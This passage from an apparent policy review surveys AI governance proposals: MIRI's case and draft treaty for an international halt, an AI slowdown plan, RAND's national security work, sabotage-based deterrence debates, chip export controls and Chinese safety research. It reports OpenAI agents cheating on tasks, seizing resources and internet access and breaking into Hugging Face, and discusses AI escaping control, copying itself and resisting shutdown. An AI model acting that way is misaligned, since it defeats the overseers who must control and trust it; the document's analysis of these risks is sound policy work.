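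The authors prefer the fourth option if governments can run it well. Their example limits each company to a 1% risk of AI takeover per month. With three companies, this adds up to about 42% over 18 months. The authors think that full speed would bring a 75% risk, and that about 40% is the best the United States could do while staying ahead of China. They acknowledge that this is enormous compared with the risks that regulators accept in aviation. The monthly limit would also have to fall if slower development lengthened the period, because a 1% limit over 30 months would allow a total risk of about 60%.

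The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States but would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. The United States could use that year to improve safety and security, and speed up again if China got close. China might also choose to slow down. This makes a short slowdown much easier to defend against the objection that China would win, but a year is much shorter than the decade in Plan A.

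On 30 September Kokotajlo presented a simpler version of the plan to a US Senate subcommittee. He told the senators there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. He asked for much more openness, complaining that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents with its AI agents and had given METR just six days on site. He also wanted companies to use much less of their compute for AI research, for example 10% instead of about half. The exact figure is still open, since Kokotajlo had mentioned 20% in July and the group had suggested 5% in August.

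The senators disagreed about China, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that a government that tightly controls the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked.

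## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: an international halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, wants governments to stop the development of more capable general AI worldwide, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, would let AI improve slowly under a deal between two governments.

For most of its history MIRI did alignment research. Its papers include work on how to make an AI system accept being shut down, and a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. It later kept much of its research private because it feared speeding up AI development, and an ambitious project in 2020 and 2021 achieved almost nothing. In April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The announcement was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but his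 pessimism was real (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

In 2024, MIRI officially shifted its main work from alignment research to persuading policymakers and the public that a halt is necessary, though it still does a little alignment research. According to its *Research* page, alignment research had gone too slowly, at MIRI and elsewhere, and was extremely unlikely to succeed in time.

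### Why MIRI expects extinction

Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue in the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) breaks the argument into steps, and people who reject the conclusion usually reject a particular step.

MIRI first argues that AI will not stop at human level. In Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and giving an AI ten times as much hardware is easier than growing a larger brain. But a Go program can play itself any number of times, while much of science needs slow and expensive experiments. This is a good reason to doubt that progress will be sudden, but not to doubt that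 AI will pass human level. An OpenAI model has already solved a well-known problem of Paul Erdős's that mathematicians had failed to solve.

Yudkowsky and Soares next claim that a superintelligence will pursue goals. A chess engine defends its pieces and sets traps, so it behaves as if it wants to win, whatever happens inside it. They argue that training an AI to succeed at difficult tasks will produce the same kind of wanting, and companies have a commercial reason to build such agents. A sceptic could reply that an AI might pursue each task it is given and nothing else, so people could direct it like a tool.

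That reply looks weaker after the summer of 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how swarms of OpenAI's agents worked together to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access. But cheating on a task is very different from having a lasting plan to take over the world.

MIRI then argues that the goals will be the wrong ones. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until an AI behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals into it, and nobody can read those numbers to find out what the AI will do outside training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected people for survival and reproduction but produced people who crave ice cream. Kraus objects that no engineer supervised evolution, whereas AI developers can stop training, test the system and change it. They could also use each generation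 of AI to help align the next.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers can safely test only systems too weak to kill everyone, and that methods that work on those systems may fail on the first one strong enough to do so. Kraus replies that they never explain why the two kinds of system should differ so sharply. This is the most important disagreement in the argument, and the book does not resolve it.

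The last step in the argument is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would defeat humanity. The book compares humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. Kraus points out that intelligence is not the same as power. In the book's main story, an AI steals a copy of itself and starts a pandemic, and better security at AI companies and biology laboratories could prevent both. Other AI systems could also monitor or fight such an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could keep those other systems on their side, so this objection depends largely on how hard alignment is.

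Some critics reject the whole approach. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, so they have an interest in the answer, but they are right that much of the book rests on analogy. That is a good reason to reject the confidence of Yudkowsky, who once told a newspaper columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

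The case for a halt requires much less certainty than that. If each of the four steps has a 60% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of extinction is about 13%. MIRI's researchers argue that even 10% is unacceptable.

### Four ways the world could respond

In 2025 MIRI published a governance research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which compares four scenarios.

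| Scenario | What happens | Attractions | Dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Countries build the means to stop AI development, then use them | Time for careful research, international legitimacy | Hard to set up, delays AI's benefits, incomplete as a strategy |
| US national project | The US government races ahead and takes control of AI development worldwide | Central safeguards, fewer actors with dangerous AI | Arms race, war, loss of control over the AI |
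| Light touch | Companies continue with little regulation | Fast economic benefits, easy because it is the default | Corporate racing, misuse of openly released models, loss of control |
| Threat of sabotage | Countries hold AI back by threatening to sabotage each other's projects | Slower progress with little cooperation | Escalation, uncertain stability |

Of the four, MIRI thinks only the halt avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. MIRI also rejects a compromise in which all countries ban AI development except for one tightly controlled international project. It considers human extinction by far the most likely result of that too (MIRI, 2025). International control would end the race, but the researchers would still not know how to align a superintelligence.

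MIRI separates the decision to stop AI from the means of doing so. The means, or "off switch", are the laws, institutions and monitoring equipment that governments would need. People who doubt that AI will kill everyone might still want an off switch, because it would also help against terrorism and conflict between great powers. Some of them already want one. MIRI reported that Anthropic, which is racing to build more capable models, said in June 2026 that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause frontier development.

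The agenda also puts war and misuse in the same comparison as extinction, although humanity could probably recover from the first two. A government might reasonably accept a higher risk of one to reduce the risk of another, depending on how likely it thinks misalignment is. Most governments probably fear a rival with advanced AI more than the AI itself.

### Limits on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a halt would require, article by article. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its executive council, on which each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would do the daily work.

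The draft limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic steps of arithmetic. It uses this limit as a second choice to limiting what a model can do, because nobody can reliably predict that before training the model.

| Training | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 7 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only listed techniques | 7 days to 2 years |
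| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | Over 2 years |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited | Over 73 days |

The last column matters because owners must register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 does 990 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format and twice as many in the 8-bit format that the authors assume. If the chips achieve half of their maximum speed, 16 of them do about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and would take 63 million seconds, or two years, to do 10²⁴ operations. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would do the same number in under three hours, which is why the draft requires continuous monitoring of large sites.

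The limit on further training looks weaker, because an unregistered cluster could reach that limit in ten and a half weeks and anyone can download strong models to start from. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both open models from 2025, each took at least four times the training compute that the draft would allow for a new model.

### Registering and watching the chips

Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities where necessary, and hand over a list of chips with their locations and serial numbers. It would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. The methods for finding chips are much the same as in Plan A. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find data centres with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about those with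 1,000. They expect that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult, and the registration limit is well below 100.

Inspectors would also check what the chips are doing. They could install cameras, measure power use, or rerun some of the work to see whether the owner described it honestly. Connecting the chips with slow network cables is another option, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not tell what a facility was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

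A country could also request an inspection of a suspected secret site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. But the council must approve such inspections by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by protecting whistleblowers and letting both countries rely on their own spies, though neither is a good substitute for the right to inspect a site.

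### Banning research

Limits on compute would soon stop working if algorithms kept improving. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes two years to train on 16 chips today would take 81 days on the same chips two years from now, and nine days four years from now.

The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general AI, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips. Work on specific uses such as drug discovery or self-driving cars could continue. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to work on restricted subjects, track where they work now, and place auditors inside some organisations. The institute estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, which makes this monitoring more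 practical than it sounds.

They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that parts of the agreement could help an authoritarian government. They answer that superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. This is a strong argument against letting the race continue, but a weaker one against a slower, more open alternative.

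The draft lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, MIRI did not think those models could do much to advance AI research. That assumption is already out of date. METR has since found that AI is probably the main reason Anthropic's progress has sped up. Interviews with human researchers would not reveal what a million copies of a model had been working on. MIRI says that once AI can substantially automate AI development, governments must control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be more invasive. An agreement signed today would probably need such controls.

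### Enforcement and countries that refuse to join

Under the draft, sanctions and visa bans come first. If they fail, or if there is no time for them, any member could take "protective actions", including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. The draft forbids using these actions to take territory or change a government, and members promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression.

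The same rules apply to countries that never joined. Members would refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them, though the draft does not stop them from renting monitored chips in member countries. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment.

These terms give small countries a strong reason to join but could not easily restrain a nuclear power. If China cheated, the council could not act without China's vote, and the United States would have to decide alone whether to bomb Chinese data centres. The paper cites the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. It also acknowledges that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

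### A halt or a slower climb

Plan A and MIRI's draft both begin with a deal between the United States and China and a search for chips. Plan A then raises capability in steps and uses AI as good as the best human experts to help solve alignment. MIRI wants to stop before AI can automate AI research, because it thinks such systems may be either too weak to solve alignment or too dangerous to trust with it. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project commented on MIRI's draft.

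The two plans also handle research differently. Under Plan A, most research is published, and a secret project can read it. MIRI would stop the most dangerous research, which would slow a secret project down and could let the agreement last longer. However, the world would forgo the benefits of better general AI during the halt, and MIRI sets no end date. Its suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include a record of solving alignment problems over several years and a consensus on which methods work.

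Scher and colleagues write that "there does not yet exist the political will" for the agreement they propose. They suggest building up to it in four stages, from joint declarations and hotlines to tested inspections and a formal treaty. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, so they do not see a national halt as a substitute for an international one.

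A staged treaty may take too long. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argues that if the leading company fails to solve alignment during an intelligence explosion, avoiding catastrophe may require a pause or very strict pacing within six to 12 months. He recommends pressuring the companies and California's government, and also Washington if there is a much worse incident than the Hugging Face attack. MIRI could answer that a pause in one state or company would not stop the others from racing. Both could be right, in which case neither approach would prevent a catastrophe in time.

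### MIRI in 2026

MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and budgeted roughly $8 million for 2026, less than GovAI but about twice as much as Forethought. The budget included $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. MIRI expected to start 2026 with about $10 million in reserve, not counting donations from its first fundraiser in six years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6 million of those donations, and MIRI has since announced further large donations. MIRI spent more promoting the book than the book earned.

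MIRI's governance researchers write mostly for the US federal government, though they have also advised on the EU's code of practice and spoken to a scientific panel at the UN. In 2026, a workshop at a leading machine learning conference accepted six of their papers, and a colleague wrote a memo on encouraging statements from China. MIRI also started AI StopWatch, a daily news service for the public that covers jobs and privacy as well, hoping to reach people who would not read about extinction. MIRI published an article in The Hill calling on the US government to lead a halt.

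In November it launched an advertising campaign, including a video for cinemas. In a LessWrong post, *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) complained that the video neither defines superintelligence nor explains why it would threaten anyone, and that viewers may confuse the term with President Trump's use of "Super Intelligence" for all AI. Another reader thought the video was fine because many people already distrust AI companies.

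Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January 2026, and MIRI says several members told it that the book had influenced their thinking. None of this has yet led to serious negotiations towards a halt. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander recalls that when he was choosing grants, he asked MIRI why he should fund it rather than more polished groups, and MIRI answered "moral clarity". Moral clarity helps in a public campaign, because a simple message is easier to remember, but it could become a handicap in negotiations over which chips to count.

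### Campaigns with similar aims

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, is the richest of the groups that campaign for similar goals. A gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 brought it about $665 million. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe. More than 100,000 people signed. The institute also gives grants, grades AI companies on safety, and works on nuclear weapons and biotechnology. When world leaders at the UN called for restraint in September 2026, Aguirre (2026) responded for the institute in *Statement*, welcoming the calls for pacing but saying that the situation needed practical solutions.

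ControlAI, which began in Britain, concentrates on a single demand, made through its *Superintelligent AI* campaign, that governments prohibit the development of superintelligence. The group lobbies legislators, works with the media and helps supporters take action. By December 2025, scores of British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in *Time*, Miotti (2026) argued that governments should not wait for another warning shot.

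A ban on superintelligence is easier to explain than a limit of 10²⁴ operations, and more people can support it. But officials can't enforce a ban until somebody decides which training runs come too close to superintelligence. Under MIRI's draft, any unauthorised training above its limits is presumed to be aimed at superintelligence. That is probably much stricter than what most people who sign a petition for a ban have in mind.

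PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, takes a position close to MIRI's. It has called for an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. Its local groups hold protests and write to politicians. It has few paid staff and depends more on how many volunteers take part than on money.

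## RAND and the Washington think tanks: AI as a national security question

RAND is a nonprofit that has done research for the US military since the 1940s. It writes mainly for officials, who have to prepare for advanced AI whether or not anyone bans it. RAND has no single position on how fast AI should advance, and its researchers publish under their own names and often disagree.

RAND has two centres for this work. It formed the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST) in October 2025 by merging its technology policy centre with one that studied biological threats. CAST's web page lists eight research areas, from AI's demand for electricity to the security of AI companies, but gives no staff number. The Center for the Geopolitics of AGI grew out of an initiative that began in December 2023. Mitre and Predd write in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that the centre's central question is how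 the US government should respond if AGI emerges.

According to RAND's *How We're Funded*, the whole organisation had revenue of $470 million in the 2025 financial year, about 40 times what GovAI spent that year. US federal agencies supplied 71% of it, and those responsible for defence and homeland security supplied just over half of the total. Gifts and foundation grants made up about a fifth, and companies less than 1%. The AI centres rely more on gifts than RAND as a whole does. RAND says donors support much of CAST's research and that its own staff choose many of the questions. RAND's donors include Longview, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and a fund that Coefficient Giving advises, so it shares some of its backers with much smaller AI nonprofits.

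CAST's director, Sella Nevo, previously led a flood-forecasting team at Google. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), he describes Canary, a project with METR that tests models for biological risks. When RAND began such tests three years earlier, models could do very little. Now they can operate remote laboratories without human help to design and make products of potential concern, and they are getting closer to making pathogens.

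### Five problems and no forecast

In March 2025 Jim Mitre, who runs the RAND division that contains both centres, asked a Senate subcommittee to imagine that an AI company had announced a new model that could, at the touch of a button, do the work of a million programmers as good as the best 1% of people. He did not say when this might happen. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), drew on a paper he had written with Joel Predd and set out five problems that AGI could cause.

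1. Wonder weapons: one country might suddenly gain a decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the enemy could not retaliate in kind.
2. Systemic shifts: AGI might change what makes a country strong, for example by making it easier to find enemy forces than to hide one's own.
3. Empowered nonexperts: a "malicious mentor" could take an amateur through the steps of writing destructive malware.
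4. Artificial entities: an AI that programs well might escape its developers' control, act across the internet and resist attempts to turn it off.
5. Instability: countries racing towards AGI might go to war over a mistaken belief about how close a rival was, even if nobody could build it yet.

Wonder weapons and systemic shifts call for different policies. If a single breakthrough could be decisive, a country should try to make it first. But Mitre notes that in military history, adopting a new technology well has usually mattered more than inventing it. If that holds for AI, an army that gets a model six months late and reorganises around it may beat one that had it first and changed nothing.

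Sixteen months after Mitre gave a hypothetical example of an escaping AI, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That week, Nevo called cyberattacks the most imminent risk from AI. He expected that models able to compromise a whole business network without a skilled person directing them might spread widely within a year.

In a talk summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre warned that progress on one problem can make another worse. For example, a crash programme to build a wonder weapon would protect a country from being second, but would also frighten rivals and make war more likely.

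In a video accompanying his testimony, Mitre advised the government to learn what the technology can do, since companies, not the government, are building it. He also said officials should look for military uses, including possible routes to a wonder weapon, and let prospective users experiment with the systems. Finally, he advised planning for emergencies, such as a loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead. None of this advice depends on knowing when AGI will arrive. Most of it has small downsides compared with being unprepared, but searching for a wonder weapon is riskier because a rival that learned of the search might speed up its own.

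Mitre and Predd argue that a government that assumes AGI will not come risks being "intellectually bankrupt" if it does. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) adds that national security leaders rarely choose their crises. The attacks of September 11, for example, reversed President George W. Bush's plan to reduce America's commitments abroad. This is a good argument for having a plan, but it doesn't show how much to spend on it. Mitre doesn't rank his five problems or estimate how likely they are.

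RAND also runs games in which officials can rehearse for AI crises. It has run hundreds of "Day After AGI" games, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. In one series, players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who meet to advise the president in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games about economic disruption and reports which capabilities and plans the players thought the country would need beforehand. Such games can reveal that nobody has the authority or a plan to deal with a crisis, but they can't show how likely the crisis is, because the designers chose the scenario.

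### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal for dealing with the race itself came from outside RAND, from Dan Hendrycks, who founded and directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does technical and policy research. The center organised the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction and, in November 2026, a much more hostile one that called Anthropic unsafe. It also funds AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits and that has published criticism of his proposal.

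*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should treat superintelligence much as they treated nuclear weapons. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published. The paper rejects three alternatives. It argues that leaving companies alone would put dangerous systems in the hands of terrorists, and that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that are supposed to trigger it. It also argues that China would see an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence by satellite and would not wait for it to succeed.

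Their argument for deterrence starts with the automation of AI research. Even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year. The leading country might then keep control of its superintelligence and be able to dominate everyone else, or it might lose control and endanger everyone. Either possibility gives a rival a reason to stop the project before it finishes.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, and think it already exists. They describe a ladder of possible attacks:

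1. Spy on the developer's staff and messages.
2. Secretly damage training, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply with malware.
4. Bomb the data centre or its power plant.
5. Threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

Defence would be difficult, because building the largest data centres underground could take three to five times as long as usual and cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in.

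To keep this standoff from turning into a war, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that countries make the escalation ladder clear to one another and build data centres far from cities. Inspections would help them tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service. Countries would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. Hendrycks hopes that the threat under MAIM will push countries towards a deal, whereas in *AI 2040* the threat to destroy computing power backs up a deal they have already signed.

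MAIM depends much more than nuclear deterrence on knowing what a rival is doing, because states threaten to attack before the rival has used its AI against anyone, rather than to retaliate after an attack.

### A red line that others can see

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, the governance researcher David Abecassis tested Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) against seven conditions for deterrence. The essay represents only his own views, though he works at MIRI. Three of the conditions concern the red line, the action that would trigger an attack. Nobody should be able to reach superintelligence without crossing it, other countries must be able to see when someone does, and everyone must know where it is.

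Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line. Abecassis objects that this leaves very little time to react, and that a country could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. A model trained to program well also gets better at AI research, even if nobody intends it. Inspections would help, but Abecassis finds the argument for them circular, because a country is supposed to win the right to inspect by threatening to attack, yet it needs inspections to know when the threat should apply. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also questions how well rivals could observe each other's progress.

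Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most forecasts put months or years between automated research and superintelligence, which is enough time to act. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has yet taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack. If all else fails, they add, a rival would learn from early and limited sabotage that it had gone too far.

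The comparison with the power grid is weak because everyone notices a blackout, whereas research is automated gradually and inside a company. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with the company's help, could only roughly estimate how much the pace of research had increased. A foreign spy would have to interpret stolen documents without anyone to ask. Ambiguity can discourage a cautious government from going too far, but it is much less useful to a government deciding whether to bomb another country.

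### A threat that others believe

Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers watch their training runs closely and could return to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, but neither stopped the other. Michael Mazarr of RAND goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

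Even effective sabotage may not deter a government from pursuing superintelligence. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had earlier pointed out that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so it might as well try. If a government values superintelligence at 20 times what it would lose if its project failed, racing is worth the gamble unless sabotage has more than about a 95% chance of working. That threshold is lower if the government also fears losing control of its own AI. Otherwise the threat has to include harm beyond the loss of the project, which could turn a limited attack into a war.

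Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even if it failed to stop a determined country. That country would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and it might choose less dangerous methods. If it refused inspections and kept going, everyone else would know its intentions. They also stress that AI companies are badly protected, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

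These replies make a good case that sabotage could slow a race, but the original claim was that it would deter one. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney separates two questions that much of the debate confuses: whether countries will behave this way, and whether anyone should want them to. On the first, he estimates a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance of Chinese attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and if those happen, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%, so even an analyst who takes the idea seriously thinks it will probably not work as described.

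The answer to the second question depends on what a person fears most. Someone who thinks alignment is hopeless without a long delay might accept some sabotage to get one, while someone who thinks nuclear war is the greater danger would not.

### Escalation and the case for resilience

Mazarr and his colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's progress with near-paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence would have this effect, and that agreed escalation ladders and inspections would make it less dangerous. They are right that the race creates the fear, but a policy of attacking early gives each government less time to find out that it was mistaken.

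Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", reverses much of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its society more resilient through better cybersecurity, disaster preparation, and data centres that are spread out, hidden and defended. MAIM depends on data centres staying vulnerable, so a country could not fully adopt both policies. CAST in effect supports Mazarr's side, because it advises the government and AI companies on building data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states.

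Mazarr assumes superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment gives one country total power. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed makes a long, slow transition less likely, but it does not show that one country would leap ahead. Mazarr also says little about how to stop a rival from losing control of a superintelligence, which could harm even a resilient country.

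Several of RAND's 2026 papers develop the same approach. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making sure that the country can survive whatever happens on the way to AGI, rather than racing or slowing AI down. In July, RAND suggested that a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could still win the longer competition if it recovers better from accidents and attacks. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI only if relations between rival powers are stable enough. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race using game theory and finds that cooperation becomes possible once the players take account of shared dangers that build up,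 such as misuse and misalignment.

### The argument over chip exports

The United States already tries to slow China's AI development with export controls, a less drastic measure than sabotage. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the machines that make them. Supporters say each chip sold adds to the computing power of America's main competitor. Opponents, including Nvidia, say the controls cost American companies sales and encourage China to build its own chips.

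The US has recently loosened its rules on selling chips to China. IST, a security and technology think tank, described January 2026 as a turning point because sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China resumed. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Congress was also discussing limits on remote access, since a Chinese company that cannot import a chip may still be able to rent it in a foreign data centre.

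Other think tanks have also helped to shape this debate. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studies China's technology, skilled workers, chips and military AI, often using large datasets and translations of Chinese documents. In 2020, two of its researchers argued for controls on chipmaking machines to keep China dependent on imports. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) focuses on advanced AI and is more concerned with enforcement than CSET is. In 2024, its researchers proposed checking the location of exported chips by timing how long they take to send signed replies, a method that MIRI's report later examined.

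The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) approaches AI from a background in defence policy. Its *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* project covers dangerous capabilities, loss of control and competition with China, and aims to preserve America's advantage in computing hardware. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the views in its publications are their authors' own. In a 2025 CNAS paper, Erich Grunewald of IAPS and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, and called for much stronger enforcement.

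Researchers at all three have therefore supported controls of some kind, though mostly before the H200 decision. CSET is the most likely of the three to publish data without a recommendation. All three write mainly for federal officials and congressional staff, and CNAS has particularly close ties to the Pentagon.

Export controls also affect the risk of sabotage. Delaney points out that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American AI projects, because it has no hope of competing with them. If controls left China far enough behind, it would have the same reason. *Superintelligence Strategy* avoids some of this problem by aiming its chip controls mainly at terrorists and small rogue states. But the AI Futures Project thinks a shortage of chips gives China one of its best reasons to accept a deal. Whether controls make the world safer therefore depends partly on whether Washington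 offers a deal.

### How research reaches officials

Testimony is the most visible route, and it puts a researcher's argument on the public record and before the people who write laws and budgets. Mitre offered the senators his five problems as a checklist for judging the Pentagon's next National Defense Strategy.

Private briefings are probably more common. RAND's job advertisement *Research Lead* describes a role that involves dealing with the White House, regulators and other governments, turning technical findings into recommendations officials can act on, and organising briefings and round tables. A short briefing at the right time can matter more than a long report, but outsiders rarely find out what the researcher recommended or whether the official followed the advice.

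The think tanks also supply governments with staff. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, led the US intelligence agencies' research body, founded CSET and worked in the White House before he joined RAND in 2022. He used part of a gift from Open Philanthropy for a training programme in technology policy. Tarun Chhabra went from CSET to the National Security Council in 2021, worked on the chip controls there, and later joined Anthropic. A former researcher in government can put an idea into practice without explaining it to anyone first. But officials who hire from the same few institutions may hear the same assumptions from advisers inside and outside government, including that AI is mainly a contest with China.

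## Concordia AI and China's AI safety organisations

Concordia AI is a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore that works on AI safety and governance. It explains Chinese work on the dangers of AI to foreigners, advises Chinese organisations, and arranges meetings between the two sides. Plan A and MIRI's draft agreement both need China to sign. Concordia's reports are one of the easiest ways for someone who doesn't read Chinese to find out who in China might argue for signing.

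Brian Tse founded and runs Concordia. According to GovAI's *Brian Tse*, he advises the World AI Conference, an annual gathering in Shanghai where the government announces AI policy, and sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance. He is also a GovAI affiliate. His colleague Kwan Yee Ng manages Concordia's work with the UN and has been a writer for the International AI Safety Report, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*.

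Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) described Concordia as independent, but Concordia's public profiles do not name its funders. Chinese law makes it hard for a few foundations to fund independent research, as they do in the West. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) explains that foreign nonprofits must either register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, whose bank account must handle the money for temporary projects. The writer Nick Corvino says independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money".

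### Counting China's safety research

Concordia's main report, *State of AI Safety in China*, counts Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety and identifies the groups that write many of them. The latest edition came out in July 2026. The table compares its figures, as reported by EconoTimes, with those in the spring 2024 edition.

| | Spring 2024 edition | July 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
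| Papers a month | Nearly 15, averaged over six months | 57 in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025 |
| Key research groups | 11 | 28, including 20 at universities |

On these figures, output has doubled about every 13 to 15 months since early 2024. The growth is real, but the numbers are rough because a single month can be unusual and some of the rise may reflect growth in AI papers generally. Paper counts also don't show whether Chinese companies use the research.

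Concordia also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitor, which scores 47 models on capability and safety in areas such as cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. American models do better on average, but The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* attributes most of the gap to OpenAI and Anthropic, without which the American and Chinese fields look similar. Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold.

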